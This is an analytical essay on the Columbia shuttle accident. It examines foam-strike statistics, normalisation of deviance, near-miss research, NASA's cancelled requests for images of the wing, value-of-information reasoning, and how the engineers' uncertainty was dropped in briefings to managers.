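In 1983 a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the shuttle to the tank. NASA opened an In-Flight Anomaly and closed it after repairing the tiles, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the review documents about correcting the foam loss. After another ramp loss in 1990, engineers suspected trapped gas was the cause and poked vent holes in the nearby foam. That year NASA first described foam damage as a "turnaround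 issue", a matter of repairs between flights. In 1992 it launched a shuttle without first closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight, and by 1993 it was closing such anomalies because it considered the debris "in-family".

After Columbia came back in 1997 with 308 debris hits, 109 of them more than an inch across, engineers spent nine flights thinning and venting the foam on another part of the tank. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", although the Board notes that the work had only returned shedding to its previous level.

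The last warning came on 7 October 2002, during STS-112. (NASA did not always fly missions in numerical order, and Columbia's last, STS-107, came after STS-112 and STS-113.) Thirty-three seconds after launch, a piece of the left ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches struck the ring that joined a booster rocket to the tank. It left a gouge 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation.

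NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as on every earlier occasion when NASA had noticed foam missing from the ramp. The Program Requirements Control Board, which Dittemore chaired and Ham attended, instead assigned the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although STS-113 was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return. Program rules did not require reviewers to discuss an open action, so the earlier strike does not appear in the documents for Columbia's Flight Readiness Review.

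The schedule probably influenced this choice. A long delay to STS-113 would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and threatened a February 2004 launch date that NASA's leaders were determined to meet. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but their staff disagreed, and the Board thought the evidence supported the staff.

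On 31 October Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the reasons for flying STS-113. He said that the shuttle had never suffered "Safety of Flight" damage from foam in 112 flights, that the design and application of the ramps had not changed, that the people applying the foam each had over 20 years' experience, and that the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". But NASA had changed the ramps' design, and the workers' experience had not prevented the loss of foam three weeks earlier. An unchanged probability of losing foam was reassuring only if that probability had been low before.

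The safety office at NASA headquarters estimated a 99 per cent chance that the area would not shed foam on the next flight. It based this on a run of 61 flights that began after three known losses and so excluded them. There was one loss in those 61 flights, a rate of 1.6 per cent. The office also counted the right ramp, which cameras had never shown losing foam. Counting two ramps per flight halves the rate to 0.8 per cent, which is presumably how the office arrived at 99. The Board later counted only the left ramp and only flights with usable pictures, and found seven losses in 72 flights, or about 10 per cent.

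Ham reread Smelser's slides on 21 January, while Columbia was in orbit, after McCormack forwarded them with the comment "it kinda says that it will probably be all right". Ham wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Neither she nor Dittemore had challenged the rationale at the October review. The Board believes she was mainly worried about the next launch, which NASA might have to delay if the rationale did not hold up. But if past landings could not justify launching another shuttle, they also could not show that foam had left Columbia unharmed.

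### Which flights should count?

The statistics behind Smelser's strongest point are easy to check. If every flight has the same chance p of a fatal foam strike, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 per cent per flight, a clean record over 112 flights would occur about 32 per cent of the time. With a risk of 2.6 per cent it would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 2.6 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound, because a higher risk would produce so clean a record less than one time in 20. (Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same answer.)

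The bound means that the record could not rule out a risk of 2.6 per cent, not that the risk was that high. At that rate, NASA would lose a crew about once in 38 flights. The 112 flights include Challenger's last, which ended during launch and so did not test re-entry. Leaving it out barely changes the result.

The same calculation gives very different answers when one counts other things:

| What one counts | Cases without a fatal foam strike | 95% upper bound on the risk per case |
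|---|---|---|
| All flights before Columbia's last | 112 | 2.6% |
| Earlier flights on which cameras showed foam loss | 64 | 4.6% |
| Earlier known losses from the left ramp | 6 | 39% |
| Those losses that NASA knew of in January 2003 | 4 | 53% |
| Earlier known strikes by ramp foam on RCC | 0 | 100% |

NASA overlooked two of the six earlier ramp losses, in October 1992 and March 1994, until the Board asked it to review its old pictures. Smelser's slides listed three of the other four, apparently leaving out STS-112 itself. The Board's history of the ramp losses includes no earlier strike on RCC, so there was no track record for the kind of strike that destroyed Columbia.

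These bounds do not contradict each other, because they apply to different situations. Before a launch, managers need to know the risk per flight. Multiplying the one-in-ten chance of a ramp loss by a 39 per cent chance of disaster after such a loss gives about 4 per cent, which is not far from the bound for all flights. By 17 January, however, the managers knew that foam had come off and hit the wing, so the one-in-ten chance no longer applied and the many flights on which the ramp had stayed intact were irrelevant.

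A sensible rule is to narrow the class by whatever affects the damage, such as the foam's size, speed and point of impact, and to ignore details such as the date. Narrowing by every detail would leave only Columbia's last flight and make experience useless. But even a class of six is too large by this rule, because the piece that came off in 1994 measured 1 by 3 inches and the one from STS-112 hit a booster rocket instead of the shuttle.

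During the flight, engineers and managers tended instead to broaden the set of past strikes they treated as comparable. On 20 January, Mission Evaluation Room staff wrote in their log that the debris was similar in size to that of STS-112. Boeing's estimates from two days earlier put it at 800 or 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 240 for STS-112. In the log for 21 January, the staff compared the strike with those of 1983 and 1992. They described the 1983 strike as the "same event" and added that no data was available for it.

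### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. Foam loss on the shuttle roughly followed this pattern. The design rules forbade debris, so engineers treated the first losses as alarming. But the shuttle landed safely, they repaired it, and the loss became part of their experience. They judged later losses against that experience instead of the rule, so only an unusually bad one seemed to need explaining. Nobody had to decide to lower the standard, since most of the steps followed NASA's procedures, and several involved real engineering work.

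Experience can show that a rule was too strict, so flying with a deviation can be reasonable if engineers have learned why the deviation is harmless. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of Challenger, argued that engineers could not infer safety from the eroded seals in its boosters. The designers had not expected erosion, so it was a sign that they had misunderstood something. In 2002 NASA still could not explain why foam came off the ramp.

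Psychological experiments suggest why people find this hard to see. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed. Participants seem to have judged the decisions by the mission's outcome, even when luck had decided it.

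In further experiments, participants made risky choices themselves. In the materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper, students ran the daily operations of a wheeled vehicle and were given payoffs and estimates of possible wheel damage. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who had the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same holds in engineering reviews, asking managers for a probability may not reveal how complacent they have become.

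People's response to a near miss also depends on how they see it and whether it caused visible harm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions involving hurricanes, cruises and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risk when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as one that almost did. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who had read about an earlier near miss without any harm were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than those who had read about no near miss, or about one with visible bad consequences. They were also more optimistic, which accounted for part of the effect. NASA's tile repairs may have had a similar effect by making each strike seem like a completed maintenance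 job.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents after Hurricane Bertha missed them in 1996, which found no sign that this made them ignore the next hurricane. However, a false alarm is not quite the same as a narrow escape. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that Peter Madsen studied anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA missions and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. An organisation that stops reporting near misses will seem, from its statistics, to have fewer of them.

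### When a survived near miss is evidence of safety

In these experiments, participants often have information about the odds, so another person's lucky escape gives them little reason to change their minds. Engineers usually do not know the odds, so for them survival is evidence about the risk. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that a ramp strike kills the crew is equally likely to be 30 per cent or 1 per cent. She then estimates the risk per strike at 15.5 per cent. If one crew survives a strike, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate to 13 per cent, and six survivals lower it to about 4 per cent. It would therefore also be wrong to say that the earlier flights proved nothing.

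But a near miss also shows that the hazard is real. If the first strike convinces the engineer that ramps shed foam on one flight in ten, not one in 100 as she had believed, her estimate of the risk per flight rises from about 0.16 per cent to 1.3 per cent, even though the crew landed safely. Smelser's slides cited the safe landings but presented the new foam loss as no reason for concern.

Survival is strong evidence when the earlier event was at least as severe as the one in question and engineers can see that the system withstood it through its own strength. That is why they test a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry. The 1988 strike on Atlantis does not meet this standard, because the missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate. The 1992 strike on Columbia is better evidence that tiles could withstand a large piece of ramp foam, because engineers could compare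 the dent with the thickness of the tile. It was only one strike, probably at a shallow angle, but the tests of 2003 supported the same conclusion. Neither strike had tested the RCC, so somebody would have to inspect Columbia's to find out whether it had held after the 2003 strike.

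## Why were images of Columbia's wing never obtained, and when is missing data worth insisting on?

The photo analysts who discovered the strike were the first to want pictures of the wing. NASA had five camera sites that could follow a shuttle until it passed out of view. Two missed the strike, one lost track of Columbia, one produced out-of-focus images because its lens was badly maintained, and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and on 17 January they decided to ask for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

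The military had equipment that could take images of Columbia's wing. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a case study based on the accident report, this equipment was highly classified and far more capable than NASA's own. NASA had a long-standing formal procedure for requesting such help but had rarely used it. During a flight, engineers had to send a request through the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team, which would tell the Flight Dynamics Officer in Mission Control to contact the military. None of the three requests for images of Columbia followed this procedure.

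### Three requests by three routes

Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts' working group, made the first request for images on 17 January, in person, to Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's manager for launch integration at Kennedy Space Center. Hale was a good choice because he held a Top Secret clearance and had learned as a flight director how to request military images. He agreed to look into it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that he did not call the military until 22 January.

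The second request came from Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, whose employees on the Debris Assessment Team were worried. On 21 January he phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center, and asked what it would take to get pictures. Austin phoned a military support office and stressed that he was only gathering information. The officer who handled the call evidently took it as a request, because he wrote to McCormack the next morning, "We are working his request."

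The Debris Assessment Team made the third request. On the afternoon of 21 January, after two hours on the Crater results, every member supported asking for outside pictures. The managers had taken little part in the team's work, so the members agreed that Rodney Rocha, their NASA co-chair, should ask through his department, the Engineering Directorate at Johnson. At 4:41 p.m. he emailed Paul Shack, who managed its shuttle engineering office: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Rocha warned that without better pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down. He also listed things the crew might do about a damaged wing, such as adjusting the structure's temperature before re-entry.

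Because the email requesting images came through the engineering department, managers saw the images as something engineers would like to have. The Board thinks the normal route would have marked them as something the flight needed.

### Ninety minutes on 22 January

When Hale did call, he asked a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who was not the official contact, to have the military start planning. Within an hour the representative had called U.S. Strategic Command, where staff began identifying equipment that could photograph Columbia. Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, a senior official in Mission Control's parent directorate, to have the Flight Dynamics Officer make the request official, and Engelauf started to arrange it.

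Austin then phoned Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, and told her what he and Hale had done. The Board has pieced together what probably happened next. Ham asked who wanted the pictures, and Austin mentioned White's call. She then asked three other managers and Engelauf whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. All four said they had not requested pictures, knew of no official request and could not identify a requirement. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of NASA's request, a NASA liaison officer cancelled it, telling Strategic Command that NASA had found its own resources.

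Ham had some reason to ask who was behind the request. Two colleagues had approached the military without telling her, and one had called the wrong person. But she asked whether anybody had an official requirement, which ruled out unofficial requests however good the reasons for them. She has said publicly that she didn't know the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, wanted pictures, but she never asked its members.

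In NASA's follow-up, the liaison officer thanked Strategic Command for its quick response and asked that future requests come through the Flight Dynamics Officer. He also asked the command not to spend resources on a request until someone had confirmed it.

The team learned of the decision indirectly. At 11:45 a.m. Shack told Rocha by email that the office responsible for the orbiter "is not requesting any outside imaging help". The team took this as a final refusal of their own request and wondered whether their analysis was still worth pursuing. But the managers had been reacting partly to Hale's call, which stemmed from Page's request of 17 January, and did not mean their decision as a direct or final answer to the team.

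Because of this misunderstanding, the team missed another chance to get images. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not want to jump the chain of command, so he printed it and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. The next day, Barbara Conte of Mission Operations offered to pursue the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers had already decided and would not change their minds without definitive data.

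### The "mandatory need"

A United Space Alliance manager had told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". She put the matter on the agenda for the afternoon of 22 January. When the Board later asked the team's members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. They had thought the need was obvious, since nobody could reliably predict the damage without knowing where the foam had hit. But they could not point to anything that made the pictures mandatory, so they gave up.

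The engineers had to show that the wing was in danger before they could get pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. Trish Petite, the deputy head of the vehicle engineering office, said that same morning that they should wait for the analysis results before asking for pictures. It often makes sense to do an easy analysis before a difficult inspection, but only if the analysis can answer the question without the inspection. The point of impact was one of the inputs to this analysis, and pictures were the best way to find it.

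The burden of proof was reversed, so engineers had to prove that the wing was unsafe instead of managers having to prove that it was safe. Suppose everyone agreed that there was a 5 per cent chance of fatal damage, and that nobody could improve on this estimate without pictures. Managers who had to prove that the wing was safe would fail, because 5 per cent is far too high, and they would have to order the pictures. Engineers who had to prove that it was unsafe would also fail, because 5 per cent is far too low, but then nobody would order pictures. The review could never correct itself, because the lack of proof would prevent anyone from collecting any.

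The managers soon had good reason to reconsider. An hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and Ralph Roe, who headed the vehicle engineering office, whether foam was too light to do fatal damage. Roe passed the question to Calvin Schomburg, an engineer the managers regarded as their expert on the heat shield. Schomburg expected only a shallow gouge, but he wrote that damage from a large enough piece could let a hole burn through the skin at about 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile locations on the underside. Austin answered Ham with a capitalised "NO" and listed the RCC panels among the most critical areas. By mid-afternoon the managers had written confirmation that the danger depended on where and how hard the foam had struck, but nobody revived the request for images.

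Schomburg thought the pictures were unnecessary, and his opinion influenced the managers, although his expertise was in tiles, not RCC. On 23 January he phoned Boeing's analysts to ask why they wanted the pictures. They told him that something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles an hour. When he pressed them further, they said that if something went terribly wrong, they would at least know what had happened.

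### Eight other chances

Besides the three requests, the Board counted eight "missed opportunities" when someone might have discovered the damage. They fall into four kinds:

| Kind | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody followed up with the crew (2) | On 19 January Rocha asked whether the crew had instructions to inspect the wing. On 21 January managers discussed film of the tank, but nobody asked the astronaut David Brown for the rest of his. | No reply to Rocha, and no more film |
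| Officials talked but did not act (3) | NASA headquarters staff discussed a request with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised it with a safety official at Johnson and with NASA's head of safety. | No action |
| Managers stopped an attempt (2) | Hale called the military on 22 January. Conte took Rocha's concern to the flight director for re-entry on 23 January. | Ham ended the first attempt, and the flight director called the matter "a dead issue" |
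| Managers gave an offer low priority (1) | On 29 January a senior official at headquarters agreed to accept military help, but only if it did not interfere with the mission. | No pictures |

Some of these chances were better than others. Brown's film might have shown that foam was missing from the tank, but it could not have shown the wing. The crew could not have seen the damage from inside, because the foam had probably hit RCC panel 8 and the first eleven panels were not visible from the windows. Columbia was not carrying a robotic arm on this flight, so an astronaut would have had to go outside to look.

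The conversations with safety officials are troubling because their job was to question the managers' assumptions. The official at Johnson told Card he had heard that the strike was "in-family", although United Space Alliance had classed it as out-of-family the day it was discovered. NASA's head of safety said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. The offer of 29 January was circular in the same way as the "mandatory need". Headquarters gave the pictures low priority because the Mission Management Team had found no safety-of-flight issue, but the team had reached that finding without pictures.

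### Would the pictures have been good enough?

Managers, including Ham, said they would be looking for very small areas of damage and that earlier pictures had not been sharp. They may have been right about the earlier pictures, but the Board found that nobody in the flight's chain of command held the security clearance needed to know what the military's equipment could do. Hale had a clearance but was not part of that chain. The Board also found no sign that anyone at NASA, Boeing or United Space Alliance had tried to find out how good the pictures would be, or how difficult and costly they would be to get.

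The claim about very small areas also conflicts with the team's own analysis. Crater predicted gouges more than two feet long, and although the engineers discounted their depth, they still planned for a large, shallow gouge.

Some people who wanted pictures doubted that the pictures would settle the matter. Carlisle Campbell, who was responsible for the landing gear, wrote on 27 January that NASA should look at the damage with "the spy telescope", but added, "Even then, we may not know the real effect of the damage." A blurred picture could still have been useful if it gave managers a reason to send an astronaut outside. NASA's planners later assumed that it would when they worked out how the crew might have survived.

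Ham also worried that turning Columbia to show its left wing would interrupt the science experiments. That was a legitimate concern, but the interruption would have taken only a few people's time, and seven lives were at stake. Avoiding it would have been a good enough reason to go without the pictures only if they had almost no chance of helping the crew.

### Could anyone have saved the crew?

Ham told the Mission Management Team on 21 January that "there is not much we can do about it". Notes from the next day record her saying the same about any damage the pictures might reveal. Schomburg also believed that nothing could be done about severe tile damage. This view had some support, because the engineers noted on 23 January that no other re-entry path would substantially reduce the heating around the strike. But changing the path was only one option, and nobody had studied rescue or repair.

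After the accident, the Board asked NASA to work out how the crew might have been rescued if the damage had been found during the flight. NASA's planners assumed that managers would have requested pictures by 18 January, found them inconclusive the next day, and sent astronauts to inspect the wing on 20 January. They judged that the crew could easily have done this inspection. After finding the damage, the crew would have started saving supplies while workers on the ground prepared another shuttle, Atlantis.

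How long the crew could survive in orbit would have depended on their canisters of lithium hydroxide, which removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air. By resting more and working less, the astronauts could have made the canisters last until the morning of 15 February. Atlantis was due to launch on 1 March and already had its main engines. By working around the clock, NASA could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests, which would have left five days to reach Columbia. Records show the weather would have allowed a launch on those days.

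Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis alongside Columbia, with the two cargo bays facing each other. Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits, and all eleven would have come home in Atlantis. Mission Control would then have brought Columbia down in the Pacific, or left it in a higher orbit in case someone worked out a better repair.

NASA thought a repair much less likely to succeed than a rescue. Astronauts would have filled a hole, which the planners assumed was six inches across, with metal tools and scraps of titanium from the cabin. A bag of water, frozen in space, would have held the metal in place. The crew would then have flown a gentler re-entry and prepared to bail out before landing. NASA rated this plan "high risk" because it could not verify that the patch would survive.

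NASA called the rescue challenging but feasible. It would have worked only if nothing went wrong while workers prepared Atlantis or during its countdown. NASA would also have had to launch four more people with the same kind of foam ramp that had just failed, without a fix. The planners, working in hindsight, could assume that an inspection would reveal the damage. The Board said only that a rescue would have been "conceivable" if managers had established beyond doubt, before 22 January, that the damage might be catastrophic.

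By the Board's measure, the request that Ham stopped on the morning of 22 January was already too late. Page had made his request in time, a day before the deadline in NASA's scenario. The five-day delay before Hale called the military may therefore have mattered more than the cancellation 90 minutes later. The deadline was probably not quite so strict, because the plan had five days to spare. If work on Atlantis had started three days later, it might have been ready on 13 February, though by then the crew would have used up more of their canisters.

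None of this shows that the crew would have lived, but it does show that Ham's statement was an untested assumption. NASA could also have prepared for less severe kinds of damage. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, and Campbell feared that if heat got into the wheel well, the shuttle might have to land with two flat tyres. They at first ruled out simulating such a landing because the Mission Management Team had not asked for it, but later planned simulations for after hours, because astronauts were training in the simulator. Daugherty had the simulations run, and the results suggested that a crew could survive such a landing, although it would be a very serious malfunction.

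### What a look at the wing was worth

The value of information is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out if one gets certain data first. For Columbia, one can measure it in lives. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance of fatal damage, a 90 per cent chance that an inspection would reveal such damage, and a 50 per cent chance that a rescue would then succeed. These are invented numbers, but the calculation works the same way for any others:

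Expected lives saved = P(fatal damage) × P(inspection reveals it) × P(rescue succeeds) × crew

= 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 7 ≈ 0.16

In 1,000 flights like this one, 50 would have fatal damage, and without inspections all 350 people aboard those flights would die. Inspections would reveal the damage on 45 of them, and rescuers would save half of those crews, or about 158 people.

The factors multiply, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. If no rescue can succeed, inspecting the wing saves nobody, and Ham's reasoning would be correct. Inspection also saves nobody if the foam cannot have done any harm. The managers assumed both without testing either. Slightly less certainty would have made inspection worthwhile. A manager who thought it 80 per cent likely that nothing could be done, and otherwise gave a rescue even odds, would put the overall chance of a successful rescue at 10 per cent.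 On that estimate, inspections would still save about 32 people in 1,000 flights.

A fair calculation also has to include the harm that looking can do. Suppose an inspection wrongly shows fatal damage on 4 per cent of the flights that have none, and NASA sends Atlantis every time. Suppose also that each rescue flight has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone it puts at risk. After a true alarm, that means the four rescuers, since Columbia's crew would have died anyway. After a false alarm it means all eleven, because Columbia would have brought its crew home safely. The results for 1,000 flights are:

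| Chance of fatal damage | Chance that a rescue succeeds | Lives saved | Lives lost in rescue flights | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 157.5 | 12.0 | +145.5 |
| 5% | 10% | 31.5 | 12.0 | +19.5 |
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 12.0 | −12.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.3 | 9.4 | −3.1 |

In the first row, the rescue flights hardly affect the result. Even if the risk of losing Atlantis were 4 per cent, roughly the upper bound that the flight record allowed for a fatal foam strike, the flights would kill 24 people and the net gain would be more than 130 lives. They would kill more people than they saved only if the risk exceeded 26 per cent.

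The last two rows show that acting on a picture can be worse than not looking, which is a reason not to launch a rescue on weak evidence. Managers can still get the picture, since they are free to do nothing after seeing it or to check for damage with a spacewalk. In the last row, suppose a spacewalk exposes nine out of ten false alarms before Atlantis launches and confirms all the real damage. The net result changes from 3.1 lives lost to 4.7 saved, if the spacewalks themselves harm nobody. The standard of proof for getting a picture should therefore be much lower than the standard for launching a rescue, but the "mandatory need" requirement set a high standard for getting one.

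By the same reasoning, some data is not worth insisting on. The engineers could have asked for a better measurement of the foam's density, but density has only a modest effect on Crater's prediction, and they already had a reasonable figure. If they had known where the foam hit, however, they would have known whether to worry about tile or RCC. Missing data is worth insisting on when a plausible result would change what people do, the data can arrive in time, and the burden of getting it is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

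Pictures of the wing might have been worth having even if no rescue was possible. NASA planned to launch another shuttle in about a month, and Ham was already worried about the reasons for letting that shuttle fly. A picture of a hole would have shown that those reasons were inadequate. If Columbia landed safely, inspectors could examine the wing on the runway, but if it was lost, a picture might be the only direct evidence of the cause.

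### What the absence of data shows

A reviewer who cannot get data still has to decide how worried to be, and this depends on why the data is missing. Suppose again that the chance of fatal damage is 5 per cent. Somebody has seen pictures of the wing and won't release them, and the reviewer thinks such a person would withhold bad pictures 80 per cent of the time and good ones 40 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

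P(damage | withheld) = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the data is bad. How much that chance rises when the data is withheld depends only on how much more likely bad data is to be withheld than good data. If it is twice as likely, the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 34 per cent.

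Columbia's case was different because nobody had any pictures to hide. Ham ended the request without knowing the state of the wing, for reasons that would have been the same whether it was sound or broken. The ratio was therefore one to one, and the estimate stays at 5 per cent. With the error rates used above for an inspection, the possibilities compare as follows:

| What the reviewer knows | Chance of fatal damage |
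|---|---|
| Somebody looked and saw no damage | 0.5% |
| Nobody looked, for reasons unrelated to the wing | 5% |
| Somebody looked and is withholding the result (two-to-one ratio) | 9.5% |
| Somebody looked and reported damage | 54% |

A picture showing no damage would have cut the estimated risk to about a tenth of its earlier value. The managers acted as if they had that reassurance, but they had no picture, so their situation was still the one in the second row. The first two rows are easy to confuse because "We have seen no damage" is true in both.

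The lack of pictures shouldn't further reassure a reviewer who has already taken the normal sensor readings into account. Even if NASA would have taken pictures after seeing signs of serious trouble, such as a strange sensor reading, a reviewer who treats the lack of pictures as more reassurance is counting the normal readings twice.

During the flight, Daugherty sent favourable results from the landing simulations to a wide group at Johnson, including Rocha and other members of the Debris Assessment Team, but he shared the most unfavourable scenario only with his own managers and a few selected engineers. This disappointed the Board. Anyone in the wider group who assumed they had all the results would have been too optimistic.

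In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument that a suspicious audience should be able to infer bad news from silence. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average quality, a 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then realise that silent sellers had a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would prove it as well. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also prove it. In the end only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know that their quality was the lowest.

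The argument needs strong assumptions. The audience must know that the seller has the information, and the seller must be able to prove it easily and have no other reason to keep quiet. Secrecy rules and commercial concerns are both such reasons, and they also complicate outside reviews of AI developers' safety data. If good and bad results are equally likely to stay secret for these reasons, the audience again learns nothing from silence. The argument also fails if the audience isn't suspicious enough.

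Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested that last point in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment with a game much like the example. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The first player earned more if the second guessed high, while the second earned more for guessing accurately. First players tended to show high numbers and withhold low ones. Many second players were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done.

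The students playing the game had an easier task than most reviewers. They knew that the other person had the number and wanted them to guess high, and they could learn from feedback over many rounds. A reviewer seldom finds out what the missing data would have shown. Engineers reviewing a shuttle flight may still be more careful than the students were, because lives are at stake.

A reviewer can draw conclusions from missing data only if they know that somebody thought it was needed. On 23 January the Debris Assessment Team discussed adding a slide to its presentation to explain why it still wanted pictures. Many members thought the managers should hear this, but the team left the slide out when it presented its findings to the Mission Evaluation Room the next morning.

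## How did the finding become more certain on its way to the managers?

The first doubt to disappear from the finding was the one raised by the slide about pictures, which the engineers removed themselves although they shared the doubt. By nine the next morning, 24 January, the Debris Assessment Team had passed the finding to Don McCormack of the Mission Evaluation Room, McCormack had taken it to a meeting of the Mission Management Team, and it had gone from that meeting into a log. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed a transcript of the managers' discussion and quoted many of the documents around it, so we can see roughly where each doubt disappeared.

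### An all-clear before the analysis

The flight director, Steve Stich, reassured Columbia's crew about the strike before the managers had heard the analysis. He emailed the commander, Rick Husband, and the pilot, William McCool, at 11:13 p.m. on 23 January, nearly eight hours before the team's briefing. He told them about the strike only because a reporter might ask about it, and said it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning". He wrote that experts had reviewed the film and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". But the photo analysts who had reviewed the film were the first people to ask for pictures of the wing.

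Stich may have got his confidence from Phil Engelauf, the Mission Control official who had briefly helped with the request for pictures. In a timeline he wrote after the accident, Stich recalled Engelauf telling him on 21 January that the shuttle program was not concerned and that engineers were analysing the debris. Early in the managers' meeting on 24 January, Engelauf reported that the crew had received a short video of the strike and that "we made it very clear to them no, no concerns". Nobody described the analysis until 25 minutes later. Mission Control had apparently picked up the managers' own low level of concern, passed it on to the crew, and was now reporting it back to the managers as a settled matter.

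### What each speaker left out

So many engineers came to the seven o'clock briefing that people stood along the hallway. The team's presentation took 40 minutes, even after being cut to fit the schedule. The team went through five damage scenarios and said they had not finished a sixth. They stressed that they did not know where the debris had struck, and that they had used Crater, their damage model for the tiles, on a piece of foam they believed was 640 times larger than anything in Boeing's tests. They concentrated on the tiles and said little about the RCC of the leading edge. According to the Board, they ended by reporting that this limited analysis had not revealed a safety-of-flight issue.

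Some of the engineers at the briefing thought management took the analysis to show that there was no issue, which was a much stronger claim.

McCormack had about three minutes at the eight o'clock meeting and did not bring the team's slides. But he told the managers that one case was still unfinished, that the tile damage could be significant, and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how big the debris was, where it hit and at what angle.

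All of that uncertainty was about the inputs, and McCormack left out the uncertainty about the model. He introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" without mentioning that it had predicted holes deeper than the tiles, that the engineers had discounted that prediction, or that nobody had tested it on debris close to this size. He also said that the engineers saw no issue if the foam had hit the RCC. That conclusion rested on the team's judgement that foam would do less damage than a formula for ice predicted, but he did not mention the formula.

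McCormack had said that they saw no safety-of-flight issue "yet in anything that we've looked at". Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, repeated this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", and added that they would do nothing differently. McCormack agreed. When he explained that an entire tile might be missing, she asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights, and he agreed again. The tile expert Calvin Schomburg gave his opinion that there was no danger, but some people listening by phone could not hear him. Ham summarised it for them and asked for questions, but nobody asked a technical one.

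| Step on 24 January | The finding | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The team briefs McCormack, 7:00 | A limited analysis has not shown an issue | The wish for pictures, most of the doubt about the RCC |
| McCormack briefs the managers, 8:00 | No issue "yet" in the cases examined | The size mismatch, Crater's prediction, the ice formula's prediction |
| Ham restates it | "No issue for this mission" | "Yet", the unfinished case, the doubts about size, place and angle |
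| Mission Evaluation Room log, 8:59 | There "appears to be" no issue | The same doubts, though a slight hedge has returned |
| Official minutes | Nothing | The strike |

Ham and another manager, Frank Moreno, signed the minutes. Anyone who missed the meeting and relied on the minutes would not have known that the managers had discussed the debris.

### How the engineers came to agree

Managers were only partly responsible for weakening the engineers' warning. The engineers also became more confident, and they had reasons to stop arguing. On 23 January the Boeing analysts asked Schomburg why they were working so hard if the program's managers already believed that the damage was minor. He replied that the analysts were new and would learn from the exercise.

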